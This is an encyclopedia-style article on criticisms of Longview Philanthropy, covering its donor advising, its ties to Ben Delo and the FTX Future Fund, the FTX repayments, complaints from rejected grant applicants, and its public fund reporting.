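# Criticisms of Longview Philanthropy and of longtermist advising for major donors

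## What Longview does for major donors

Longview Philanthropy is a nonprofit with offices in Britain and the United States that advises wealthy people, free of charge, on how to give money away. It steers them toward work on the largest dangers, especially those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. By its own count, it had moved more than $170 million by the end of 2025. Some critics object to Longview itself, and others object to a circle of funders that includes it or to the whole movement behind it.

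An adviser like this does for several donors what the staff of a large foundation does for one. Someone who has made a fortune in software may want to spend part of it on preventing pandemics but not know who works on the problem, which groups are competent, or what they would do with another million dollars. The adviser finds out and writes grant recommendations that make the case for particular projects, and the donor can refuse any recommendation.

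Longview's thinking comes from effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with given resources. Longview also shares the view, called longtermism, that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors could never rebuild. A donor can therefore reject longtermism and still want to fund much of what Longview recommends.

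Natalie Cargill founded Longview in 2018. According to Longview Philanthropy's *About* page, Simran Dhaliwal is now chief executive and Katie Hearsum, the president, oversees operations. Michael Aird directs the AI program, and Carl Robichaud directs the program on nuclear weapons policy.

Longview Philanthropy's newest totals appear in *Business Operations Analyst/Associate*, a job advertisement from spring 2026. Longview reported directing about $100 million between 2018 and 2024 and advising on more than $70 million in 2025. It aimed to move about $200 million in 2026 and expected its staff to grow from about 25 to more than 35. These totals combine money that Longview paid out of funds it holds with money that donors gave directly on its recommendation. They do not show how much those donors would have given to the same projects without Longview.

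The most recent figure for the share that goes to AI comes from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest of grantmakers in the field, which notes that a total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The *Bulletin* appears to treat this as Longview's running total for AI. If so, AI accounted for about half of everything Longview had moved by the end of 2025, and received about $177 million more in the next six months, nearly Longview's entire 2026 target for all causes. The *Bulletin* doubles the half-year's growth to project about $350 million for 2026. A few very large gifts could produce such a jump, so the projection is less reliable than the totals it is based on. Even at that pace, Longview would remain well behind Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, which the *Bulletin* projects will give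 about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026.

### From the search for projects to the follow-up

Suppose a small team of engineers wants money to develop a way of checking how many advanced chips a data center is using to train AI. Longview Philanthropy makes grants for this kind of work, and its *Grantmaking* page lists the steps such a request would go through.

Longview's researchers start by choosing a field. They look for problems that would matter enormously if solved, that allow quick progress, and that other funders neglect. They then pick the sub-fields where extra money should achieve the most. Longview says, for example, that before COVID-19 it was already looking for projects on faster ways to produce vaccines. Outside experts help with this research. Longview describes them as people who lead large foundations, hold high government office or publish leading science.

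The engineers might reach Longview's longlist through its research or its network of experts. They might also have formed a team because Longview was looking for one. *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, a Longview Philanthropy job advertisement from June 2026, lists duties that include persuading organizations to start new teams, finding founders for new organizations, and publishing calls for proposals. An adviser that does this helps create the options it later presents to a donor.

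Longview investigates grants in two stages. In the first, staff ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, which assumptions the case for it depends on, how capable the key people are, what similar work has achieved, and how the project might fail or do harm. They also ask what would happen if Longview recommended nothing. If another funder would fund the project anyway, a gift from Longview's client mostly frees that funder's money for something else.

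In the second stage, staff work through the remaining questions, settle the budget and make concrete predictions about the results. For the engineers, staff might predict a 60 percent chance of a working prototype within eighteen months. The project goes forward if at least two team members consider it exceptional.

Longview calls its approach "hits-based giving", an idea it takes from venture capital, where one great success can make up for many failures. It also describes itself as risk-neutral, which means that it values a one-in-ten chance of a huge benefit as highly as the certainty of a benefit a tenth the size. This makes its advice hard for outsiders to judge, because a grant that achieves nothing may still have been a good bet. A fair assessment would need a long run of grants and the predictions Longview made for each.

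The donor receives those predictions in a written report, which opens with a summary and sets out the evidence, the main premises, the best case against the grant, Longview's reasons for still recommending it, and a plan for tracking progress. It is harder to know how closely each grant follows the full routine. The June 2026 advertisement allows for "very brief and rapid investigations and writeups where warranted", and a year earlier Longview claimed in *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* that external experts "often" provided review.

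If the donor agrees, Longview checks how the engineers' organization governs itself, whether it has registered with the proper regulator, and whether it expects major changes. The donor can then pay through a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor proposes grants. The engineers sign a letter confirming receipt and agree to answer later questions. At regular check-ins, Longview's staff ask whether the grant has made the world better, how the results compare with what they expected, and whether they would make the same grant again. Renewing the grant requires a new investigation.

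Nearly all of this is Longview's description of itself. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, provides a partial check in its profile *Longview Philanthropy*. Its researchers evaluated Longview only as a grantmaker on catastrophic risks, and on that basis recommended the fund that Longview ran for the general public. They did not evaluate its advice to major donors, which the profile describes as the source of most of Longview's impact. Giving What We Can also created the public fund with Longview, so its evaluation was not fully independent.

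### Three channels and their reports

Donors can give through Longview in three ways, depending largely on the size of the gift. Longview offers its fullest service to people who give more than $1 million a year, according to its home page, *Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*. They get teaching on the risks, introductions to experts and other philanthropists, a giving strategy, individual recommendations and reports on results.

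In *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors* (2025), Longview announced a second tier for people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for doing so. They can see the AI team's top recommendations or give to the Frontier AI Fund, Longview's private AI fund for major donors. Longview argued that these donors could fill gaps left by the biggest funders, for instance when a project can accept money only from donors in a particular country. It said that because of these gaps, an extra donation can be several times more valuable than money from existing donors.

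| Channel | Size of gift | Who chooses the grants | Who receives the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual advice | Over $1 million a year for the full service; over $100,000 a year for AI recommendations | The donor | The donor |
| Private funds, such as the Frontier AI Fund | Over $100,000 a year | Longview | Contributors; Longview also offers the Frontier AI Fund's first report to people considering a gift of over $100,000 |
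| Public funds, such as the Emerging Challenges Fund, which closed in 2026 | Any | Longview | Anyone |

Longview acts as an adviser in the first row and as the grantmaker in the other two. A donor who takes individual advice can read the case against a project and turn it down, but one who pays into a fund leaves that choice to Longview.

The private fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page. The average was a little over $600,000 each. The Emerging Challenges Fund drew on a far broader public, with 2,000 donors according to the title of Longview's appeal *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

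Longview sends the fund's reports only to donors. According to Giving What We Can, the stated reason is that this lets Longview use the money for "confidential, risky, or large-scale projects". The reason is clearest for confidential work. If the engineers' method exposed a weakness in a chip maker's security, publishing it could do damage. With risky projects, privacy may protect a grantee from embarrassment or a donor from controversy, but it is less obvious that it serves the public interest. Size alone gives no evident reason for secrecy. Longview may need rich contributors to pay for a large grant, but it could still publish the grant afterwards.

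### Who pays for the advice

Longview can work without fees because other donors cover its operating costs. *Longview Philanthropy*, an undated profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, lists Open Philanthropy, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah, Justin Rockefeller and Rafael Albert, along with unnamed private philanthropists and foundations. Open Philanthropy's support included a grant of over $15 million for operational costs, recorded in *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)*.

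The arrangement reduces a common conflict of interest. Longview has less reason than an adviser who depends on clients' fees to flatter clients or to keep them giving through its own products. But it has a reason to keep its operating funders happy, and some of them hold strong views about which projects deserve money.

Longview says little publicly about whether its operating funders can influence its recommendations. In the 2025 job advertisement, it described everything it offers as "free-of-charge, independent, and often reviewed by external experts", but didn't specify from whom it is independent. In its grantmaking principles, it promises never to tell donors simply what it thinks they want to hear, which covers the honesty of its advice. Neither statement includes a rule barring operating funders from proposing, vetoing or seeing recommendations in advance, which would be a stronger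 safeguard. The lack of such a rule in these statements is not evidence that any funder has interfered, but a client who wants that assurance would have to ask for it.

Critics of Longview and similar advisers raise four objections. The first is that some donors' money is tainted. Ben Delo, an early client, made his fortune in cryptocurrency, and critics ask what an adviser owes the public when a client's money comes from a business in legal trouble. The second is that advisers are secretive toward applicants, small donors and the public. The third is that influence is too concentrated, because a few funders and their advisers decide much of what a whole field can afford to do. The fourth is that the priorities are mistaken, and that money spent on the far future or on speculative dangers would do more good elsewhere.

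## Money from cryptocurrency: Ben Delo and the FTX Future Fund

Longview advised Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, on how to give his money away. It also accepted a grant from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of a rival exchange, to spend on projects Longview chose. US prosecutors later won convictions against founders of both exchanges. Critics say that people who court donors should first find out where the money comes from, but most direct this complaint at effective altruism as a whole, or at one of its leaders, and do not name Longview.

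### Ben Delo, an early client

Delo worked as a software engineer at IBM and JP Morgan before helping to start BitMEX. Through a childhood friend he met William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. MacAskill introduced him to Effective Giving UK, Longview's name at the time. Gunther's *Meet Ben Delo, the billionaire philanthropist* reports that Delo had been a client for more than a year by June 2019. He had just signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth. MacAskill had also gained a donor for his own new charity, the Forethought Foundation, to which Delo had provided seed funding.

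Karnofsky (2019), in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo*, credited Effective Giving with helping Delo settle on the long-term future as his top priority. Effective Giving also initiated Delo's partnership with Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led at the time. Delo was to provide about $5 million a year at first, and Open Philanthropy would choose the grants.

In October 2020 the US Department of Justice and the US derivatives regulator filed charges against BitMEX and several people involved with it, including Delo. The criminal case was about weak safeguards against money laundering, not theft from customers. The day after the news broke, Effective Giving UK posted a joint notice on the Effective Altruism Forum with the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Delo had agreed to fund. The three groups wrote that they had first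 learned of the charges from press reports, that nobody had yet made any findings, and that they would keep following the case.

Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and added a note to Karnofsky's announcement saying that it had never received any of Delo's money. It had already told a few grantees that Delo was paying part of their grants, and its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid the full amount instead.

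Readers of the joint notice disagreed about whether a charity should refuse such a donor. One reader, a board member of a charity that Delo had funded, thought a charity should need very strong reasons to refuse a gift. The board member argued that if a few thousand dollars can save a life, refusing a gift must do a great deal of good to be justified, and that even a guilty donor should have the chance to do something useful with the money. Where a gift might damage a charity's reputation or distort its priorities, the board member proposed accepting it anonymously. Others said that breaking the law is different from acting immorally, and doubted that Delo had done anything especially wrong.

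Another reader saw problems with anonymity. The senior staff who look after large donors usually also set a charity's strategy, so it is hard to keep the donor's name from them. Outsiders cannot verify that a donor has no influence, and may stop cooperating with the charity. A donor can also use a secret gift as leverage by threatening to reveal it. Anonymity is even less practical for an adviser like Longview, which can hardly plan a client's giving without knowing who the client is. The board member later withdrew the argument and, after a private conversation, came to agree with the Centre's more cautious approach.

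As part of that approach, the Centre hired an outside firm to research everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year, and arranged for another company to trace cryptocurrency donations. Its staff expected more donors from industries where the law was still unsettled. They also worried about spreading the idea that it doesn't matter how people earn money as long as they give it away. One reader doubted that the new checks were worth the fees, the staff time and the annoyance to donors. The new rules covered the groups that were legally part of the Centre, and Effective Giving UK was not yet one of them.

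Delo pleaded guilty in 2022 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, a US law against money laundering, and agreed to probation and a $10 million penalty. President Donald Trump pardoned him in March 2025. The pardon lifted the penalties of the conviction but did not change what he had admitted about how BitMEX operated.

### The Future Fund's $15 million grant

By the time FTX offered money, Longview had joined the Centre's legal structure. The charity that once had the Centre's name had become Effective Ventures, which had a British arm and an American one. Effective Ventures was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that provides a shared legal entity for several projects and holds their money. Longview became a joint project of both arms in January 2022, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022).

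The Future Fund made its $15 million grant the next month. The fund's money came from the businesses of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, who had promised to give away his whole fortune. In an update that June, the FTX Future Fund (2022) described the grant as support for Longview's independent grantmaking on nuclear weapons policy, research into which global problems matter most, and other longtermist issues. The fund was testing ways to give away large sums quickly, and it regarded the Longview grant as an experiment in letting another grantmaker choose the projects. The grant was about a ninth of the $132 million the fund had committed by the time of the update.

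Longview's website listed as advisers both MacAskill, who also advised the fund, and Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, as Kahn reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). Both men were also trustees of Effective Ventures' British arm, the charity that housed Longview. Beckstead therefore ran the fund that made the grant while advising the recipient and helping to govern the charity that housed it.

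The overlapping roles make it harder to see who would have asked awkward questions about FTX, since Longview would have been examining the finances of a fund run by one of its own advisers. The overlap is not evidence of misconduct, and a trustee with a conflict can step out of a decision. A Forum post, *Bad omens in current EA governance*, complained more broadly that a single board at Effective Ventures could influence many projects that looked independent, including Longview. Its author corrected significant errors after readers pointed them out, but stood by the main point.

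The Future Fund's staff resigned together on November 10, 2022, as FTX collapsed (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They expected the fund to be unable to honor many of its grants and, Kahn reported, had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind it. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

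### How much arrived, and who paid it back

When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its estate can try to recover money it paid out earlier, including gifts, and share it among those it owes. Effective Ventures had legally received Longview's grant, so the FTX estate pursued Effective Ventures. According to Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, the estate asked a Delaware judge in November 2023 to approve a settlement in which the charity's American arm would pay more than $22.5 million. A month later, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that its two arms had together paid the estate $26,786,503. This equaled everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, including whatever part of the Longview grant had reached them.

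The size of that part is harder to work out. In *Habryka's quick takes*, a discussion thread on the Forum, a commenter summarized how the settlement motion (document 3745 in the case) divided the American arm's money among its projects. The commenter gave figures for the smaller shares and described the rest as "Mostly CEA and Longview" (CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism).

| FTX money received in 2022 | Amount |
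|---|---|
| British arm of Effective Ventures | $4.2 million |
| American arm of Effective Ventures | $22.5 million |
| – for the Atlas Fellowship, a program for high school students | $2.5 million |
| – for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can | about $750,000 each |
| – remainder, mostly for the Centre and Longview | about $18.5 million |

The Future Fund had promised the Centre $13.9 million and Longview $15 million, or $28.9 million together. Even if all of the British arm's money was also for these two, they would have received less than $23 million between them, so at least $6 million of the promised money apparently never reached Effective Ventures. Longview's share was probably between $4.6 million and $15 million. The lower figure assumes that the Centre received its whole grant through the American arm, and the higher figure assumes that Longview did, which would have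 left the Centre only about $3.5 million. The estimate relies on a commenter's rounded figures and assumes that the Centre had no other FTX grants.

Effective Ventures promised that its projects would not have to raise money for the settlement. It said that all the money paid to the estate came either from FTX or from another, unnamed donor who agreed to that use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy, whose importance to the movement grew after FTX failed.

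The estate could also have pursued the groups that received FTX money through Longview. But according to a commenter in the same thread, its lawyers told the court that suing many small recipients of such onward grants would cost more than it was worth. Effective Ventures made one of the larger repayments. *FTX examiner report*, another Forum post, reports that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. If that total includes Effective Ventures' repayment, that repayment made up more than a third of it.

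### The inquiry and Longview's separation

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, held an inquiry into the British arm of Effective Ventures. According to a passage from its report that Habryka quoted, the charity took independent legal advice, decided to settle, and then informed the Commission, which neither ordered the repayment nor took part in the negotiations. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023), the British arm's settlement cost £3,340,021. The trustees also reported that every project affected by the bankruptcy had by then adjusted its plans or found other funding.

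Effective Ventures also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and messages, and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known of the fraud. The finding covered the leaders of its projects, which included Longview when the investigation ended in September 2023. Effective Ventures paid for the investigation and kept the details private, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. A person can have good reasons to distrust a donor without knowing of any fraud, and Effective Ventures acknowledged in its December 2023 statement that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern.

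Longview now has its own legal entities, but the dates make it hard to treat the change as an escape from the FTX scandal. Companies House's *Filing history for LONGVIEW INC. LTD (14444004)* shows that its British company was created on October 26, 2022, about two weeks before FTX went bankrupt, though this does not prove that Longview had already decided to leave Effective Ventures. Effective Ventures decided in November 2023 to turn all its projects into independent organizations, partly because FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of a shared structure more obvious. Longview completed its exit on February 1, 2024.

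In April 2024 Longview Philanthropy still described the British company as a subsidiary of its American charity. The current version of its *Organizational Structure* describes the two as independent organizations that work together and have separate boards. Justin Rockefeller, one of Longview's operating funders, sits on the American board.

### What a check could have found

After FTX collapsed, some observers argued that effective altruists should never have taken donations from people who had made their money mainly in cryptocurrency. According to Kahn's summary, they objected that the industry was speculative and lightly regulated and had a record of fraud and money laundering. A ban would have kept out both Delo and Bankman-Fried, but it would also have turned away honest donors and deprived projects of the money they might have given. It would be fairer to judge Longview by what an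 ordinary check could have found at the time.

A check on Delo in 2018 might have found the problem, because the offense lay in BitMEX's everyday business. An adviser could have asked how the exchange verified its customers' identities, or paid a specialist lawyer to look into it. The adviser might have received a false reassurance, but did not need hindsight to ask. Even a skeptical observer could overlook the issue. When Gunther profiled Delo in 2019, he questioned whether Delo should spend so much on the far future, but not how BitMEX operated.

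An adviser's checks on its donors matter more than the sums it handles might suggest. MacAskill introduced Delo to Effective Giving, which introduced him to Open Philanthropy, and grantees then heard that he was helping to pay for their work. Each introduction made the next one easier. If everyone in such a chain assumes that someone earlier looked into the donor's business, nobody will have checked it.

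FTX was a harder case in early 2022 because Bankman-Fried was hiding a fraud that a routine background check would probably not have exposed. The Centre's rules for donors giving more than $20,000 should, on paper, have covered FTX, but they did not keep the money out. Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems, is an apparent counterexample, because its trustees rejected a $7.5 million offer from the Future Fund after due diligence. But its director, Max Roser, did not tell Kahn what the trustees had found or when they decided. The case therefore shows that a charity could refuse FTX's money, but not that the trustees foresaw the fraud.

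Blaming Longview for missing the fraud is therefore mostly hindsight. It is more reasonable to ask what Longview had learned from Delo. Sixteen months before the FTX grant, it had put its name to a public notice about criminal charges against a cryptocurrency donor, so it had reason to know that a cryptocurrency fortune could run into legal trouble, even if it had no reason to suspect Bankman-Fried in particular. A charity in that position can limit the damage by spending a large gift slowly and keeping some in reserve. Kerry Vaughan, a former employee of the Centre who broke with the movement, made a related criticism of MacAskill. Vaughan said that MacAskill stopped mentioning Delo after the indictment but kept praising Bankman-Fried.

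Refunds do not repair every harm, because a donor also gains a good reputation from working with respected advisers and charities. Customers may trust an exchange more if they believe its founder is giving the profits away. MacAskill recognized this after the collapse, in a passage Kahn quoted: "If that goodwill laundered fraud, I am ashamed."

Effective Ventures reported in December 2023 that it had tightened its checks on donors. Longview left seven weeks later, so it now has to set its own standard. The checks it describes on its *Grantmaking* page apply to the organizations that receive money. To judge its checks on donors, an outsider would need to know who looks into a new client's wealth and what findings would lead Longview to turn the client away.

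## What applicants, small donors and the public are told

The Center for AI Policy was a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong safety laws on advanced AI. Its main proposal would have required licenses for the most powerful systems and testing by independent auditors. Its staff met congressional aides more than 400 times in two years. The Center ran out of money and shut down in 2025, after Longview and four other funders had turned it down. That June its director, Jason Green-Lowe, published Longview's rejection email in full and argued that nobody could tell from it why the Center had been rejected.

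### A rejection without a stated reason

Longview told the Center by email that the Center was doing good work, but that AI policy had more promising projects than Longview's most reliable donors could fund. Longview had reached this conclusion after finishing several other investigations and talking to those donors. It did not expect to find money for the Center before the end of the year but was willing to look again later. The email contained no criteria, scores or specific criticism, and Green-Lowe reported that nothing more detailed followed.

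Of the other four funders, Open Philanthropy gave the fullest answer. It doubted the Center's political skills, found its lobbying record too weak, and said that money for lobbying groups was scarce, partly because gifts to them get less favorable tax treatment. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard form. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported the Center before, passed on comments from anonymous advisers, one of whom had mainly relied on what people in Washington said. Macroscopic Ventures wrote only that it had consulted some advisers and decided against a grant.

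Green-Lowe thought this informality came from inexperience. He read the online biographies of the people who choose AI grants at the five funders. A few had worked for mainstream charities, but he found nobody who had chosen grants at a foundation outside effective altruism. He was criticizing the group as a whole, and at Longview the point applies only to the AI team. Carl Robichaud, who runs Longview's nuclear program, led nuclear security grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation, a large traditional foundation, for more than a decade. Green-Lowe urged Longview's AI staff to learn from him.

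Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the dispute. Donors had spent about $2 million on the Center, and he ended his account by offering to return full-time if new money appeared. A former colleague later acknowledged that the Center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. The colleague had at first blamed funders' attitudes to lobbying more, but gave the Center's mistakes more weight after talking to people who knew the funding world. Those mistakes may well explain the rejections, but not why Longview gave no reasons. A frank answer would have been most useful to an applicant with such problems.

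Longview does not appear to have replied publicly. Green-Lowe sent a draft to all five funders a week before publishing it. Several people offered corrections, but he wrote that none of them changed his main point.

Longview has since published information that bears on Green-Lowe's criticisms. In November 2025 it reported that its AI team had supported US policy advocacy that year as an underfunded priority, so it was not refusing to fund all such work. Green-Lowe had also asked whether Longview makes any estimates for the projects it rejects. In its June 2026 job advertisement, Longview expected staff to give "transparent reasoning", based on estimates of cost-effectiveness, for declining grants as well as for approving them, but it did not specify whether applicants would see that reasoning. It also welcomed experience in government, political campaigns, advocacy or grantmaking, which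 is close to what Green-Lowe had recommended, although a background in think-tank research could also qualify.

### Would a scoring rubric help?

Green-Lowe spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the US Pacific region. He and his colleagues scored each application on a written rubric. A housing program could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, up to 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored qualities that couldn't be counted, and anyone could look up the results. Green-Lowe wants AI funders to publish similar rubrics, though funders could still overrule the total score if they wrote down why.

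The cost would be manageable. By Green-Lowe's figures, an average foundation's overhead is 11 to 15 percent, and 5 percent of that overhead would give Open Philanthropy at least $600,000 a year to spend on rubrics for AI policy. The same percentages of the $70 million that Longview advised on in 2025 come to about $400,000 to $500,000, enough to pay roughly two grantmakers at the salaries Longview advertised in 2026.

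It is harder to say whether rubrics would lead to better grants. A shelter can count the people it houses, but the Center was trying to make a future catastrophe less likely, and Green-Lowe himself stressed that funders in this field get very little feedback on what works. If nobody knows whether ten meetings with congressional aides matter more than one edit to a bill, whoever writes a rubric can only guess how many points to give each.

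A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested to Green-Lowe that funders compare projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A $2 million project that lowered the chance by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms at $20,000 each. But if the project could avert anywhere from 1 to 100, the cost of each could range from $20,000 to $2 million. The manager later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on judgment. Green-Lowe responded that funders who cannot estimate a project's effect even to the nearest factor of ten don't know enough to choose between individual grants.

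Another grantmaker worried that applicants would chase points, for example by booking hundreds of useless meetings with junior aides. To deal with this, Green-Lowe would also score the quality of the meetings. Somebody would have to judge that quality, so a rubric would still depend on opinion. But applicants could see what the funder valued and plan accordingly, and outsiders could object to the rubric.

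One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told Green-Lowe that no functional fund in the world has formal criteria. But the European AI & Society Fund, a funder in AI policy, told applicants in its *Call for Proposals* for work on implementing the European Union's AI Act that it would assess them against weighted criteria. This was an open competition for €400,000, in which every applicant filled in the same form. Longview often finds projects itself or helps to create them, and a common scale suits those projects less well. But it also issues calls for proposals, and it could easily publish its criteria and their weights for those.

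### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can examined Longview's grantmaking in 2023, while deciding whether to recommend its public fund, the Emerging Challenges Fund. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) estimated that the investigation took only about ten researcher-days per organization, much of which went on planning and correspondence. The researchers saw partial information on all the fund's grants and some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations, with some details redacted.

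Giving What We Can had helped create the fund. It had also written the fund's public reports, but gave up that job partway through the evaluation. Both organizations also still belonged to Effective Ventures. Townsend set out these conflicts of interest near the start.

Townsend had a very positive impression of Longview's process. For one of the fund's grants, Longview had consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made some of the money conditional on the first year's results. The researchers looked for gaps in the reasoning and found none, but the subject was technical and they had to take most of the main premises on trust. For an older grant, they could check Longview's forecasts against public information, and the grantee's results had matched or exceeded those forecasts.

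Other investigations were less thorough. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. In at least one case its staff had barely discussed how large the grant should be. Townsend did not think the variation was necessarily a fault, since Longview mostly wrote more about larger grants. The evaluation offers little evidence about the Center's complaint, because the researchers saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but did not fund.

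Longview also had no standard measure of a grant's benefits and no fixed threshold for funding a project. Townsend raised this with Longview and was persuaded that it might be the right choice. Longview made few enough grants to rank the candidates and fund those at the top. Setting and updating a threshold would have taken time away from finding and assessing projects.

Ranking may be efficient for Longview, but it creates the problem Green-Lowe complained about. Applicants lose to rivals they cannot see, and the standard rises whenever a stronger rival appears. The Center's rejection email fits this pattern, since Longview decided after looking at other projects.

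A fixed bar alone would not have satisfied Green-Lowe either, because applicants who learn that they scored below it still don't know what to fix. The Long-Term Future Fund, which sent the Center a standard form, has a fixed bar. Its managers score applications from -5 to +5, and at one point a grant needed an average above 2.9. Townsend thought the fund's processes had more room for improvement than Longview's.

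Longview told Townsend that it would consider changing its approach if it began making many more grants. It has since grown a great deal. It supported more than 50 projects in 2025, had ten grantmakers by the end of that year, and aimed to move nearly three times as much money in 2026. Ten people will find it harder than a small team to keep a single informal ranking consistent, so the reason Townsend accepted in 2023 is weaker now. Longview does not appear to have announced a fixed bar.

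### What a small donation paid for

The evaluation also found that the fund often made fungible grants, meaning grants to projects that another funder would otherwise have paid for. If the fund passed a donor's $100 to a nuclear policy group that Open Philanthropy was about to support, the donor might in effect have added $100 to Open Philanthropy's budget.

Townsend did not count this against the fund, as long as Longview coordinated well with other good funders. The researchers saw plenty of indirect evidence of this coordination but did not check any detailed examples. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to pay for work that nobody else would support.

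Longview and Giving What We Can were open from the start that gifts to the Longtermism Fund could free up money from Open Philanthropy and Longview's other donors for other uses. In *Announcing the Longtermism Fund*, Townsend, Sim and colleagues (2022) told donors that they might not want to give if their values differed from those of these funders. The warning was fair but hard to act on, because a small donor cannot fully check what the freed money might support. Giving What We Can notes on its page about the fund that many of Longview's recommendations are not public.

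### Four years of public reports

The fund began in August 2022 as the Longtermism Fund. Its founders hoped that in the best case it would grow like GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs hundreds of millions of dollars a year to charities. They wanted to support organizations whose work ordinary donors could understand, and promised to explain the reasoning behind each grant. A reader asked Townsend and colleagues whether this would exclude the best projects if those were hard to explain. Townsend answered that the fund could refer such projects to other funders.

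Giving What We Can wrote the Longtermism Fund's first two grant reports. *Longtermism Fund December 2022 grants report* (2022) gave a short description and a statement from Longview for each grant, and readers praised the fund's transparency. The second report, *Longtermism Fund* (2023), came out two months late and followed the same pattern. It included a $220,000 grant to ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether AI systems have dangerous abilities. Longview cited the group's strong plan and promising early progress, but the report did not discuss how the grant might fail.

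In almost every case where Townsend could see Longview's internal reasoning, it covered possible downsides or the case against the grant, but the public reports left this out. Donors to the public fund had seen only the case in favor, unlike Longview's individual clients. Townsend blamed Giving What We Can for much of the omission and recommended that Longview write more even-handed reports.

Longview took over the reports in November 2023 and gave the fund its new name.

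| Report | Written by | Grants covered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Giving What We Can | Four, worth $175,000 |
| August 2023 | Giving What We Can | Five, worth $562,000 |
| 2024 | Longview | About $1.3 million to ten organizations, with updates on eight grants from 2023 |
| 2025 | Longview | Six, in a year when donors gave $1.5 million |
| Final report | Longview | Promised for late 2026 |

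The updates on old grants were an improvement. In its announcement of the 2024 report, Longview Philanthropy listed a result for each grant from the year before, such as discovering weaknesses in a powerful AI system, but no disappointments. It said the full report covered each project, how it was meant to have an effect, and the organization's track record. Longview called the 2025 report a "top-level overview" of the fund and its grants. Neither description mentions downsides. The announcements give no sign that Longview took Townsend's advice, though they are too short to prove that the reports were one-sided.

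Longview began to look for gaps that other donors could not or would not fill, which partly answered the worry about fungible grants. More than half of the fund's 2024 money, $733,000, went to six European civil society groups that were helping to draft a code of practice under the AI Act. These groups needed money quickly, and having many small donors helped them show that they did not depend on any single interest.

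Longview closed the fund in 2026, explaining on its *Emerging Challenges Fund* page that running a public fund across several causes takes sustained time and attention, while Longview's particular strength is advising major donors. The fund's relative size makes this believable. It had granted just over $3.5 million in four years, about 2 percent of the $170 million Longview had moved by the end of 2025. The share falls to about 1 percent if the total includes the $177 million Longview seems to have directed to AI in the first half of 2026.

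Longview suggested that donors give to Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund. Longview had not evaluated that fund in depth, and the fund had given money to the Emerging Challenges Fund. Longview planned to make a last round of grants from donations received by September 30, 2026, and to publish a final report later that year. On November 21, its website still described the report as planned.

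Little regular public reporting remains. Longview's website describes its methods and names some of the organizations it has supported. Longview called its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund public when it announced the 2024 report, but in November 2025 it listed the fund among its private ones, whose reports go only to donors. Giving What We Can did not look at the Emerging Challenges Fund again in its next round of evaluations. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* instead covered a global health fund and two programs run by Animal Charity Evaluators.

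### Reasons for confidentiality

In an early essay, which first appeared on GiveWell's blog, Open Philanthropy described the drawbacks of publishing the reasons for a grant. Writing frankly about a grant means writing about the grantee, and good organizations may stay away if they expect public criticism. Funder and grantee could spend weeks or months negotiating the wording. Many decisions rest on guesswork, and a funder that publishes careless guesses can lose its readers' trust.

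Open Philanthropy still thought at the time that openness was worth the effort. Its staff corrected their own mistakes while drafting, readers could check any claim they doubted, and new donors could learn how to give. It did not think every funder needed to be as open.

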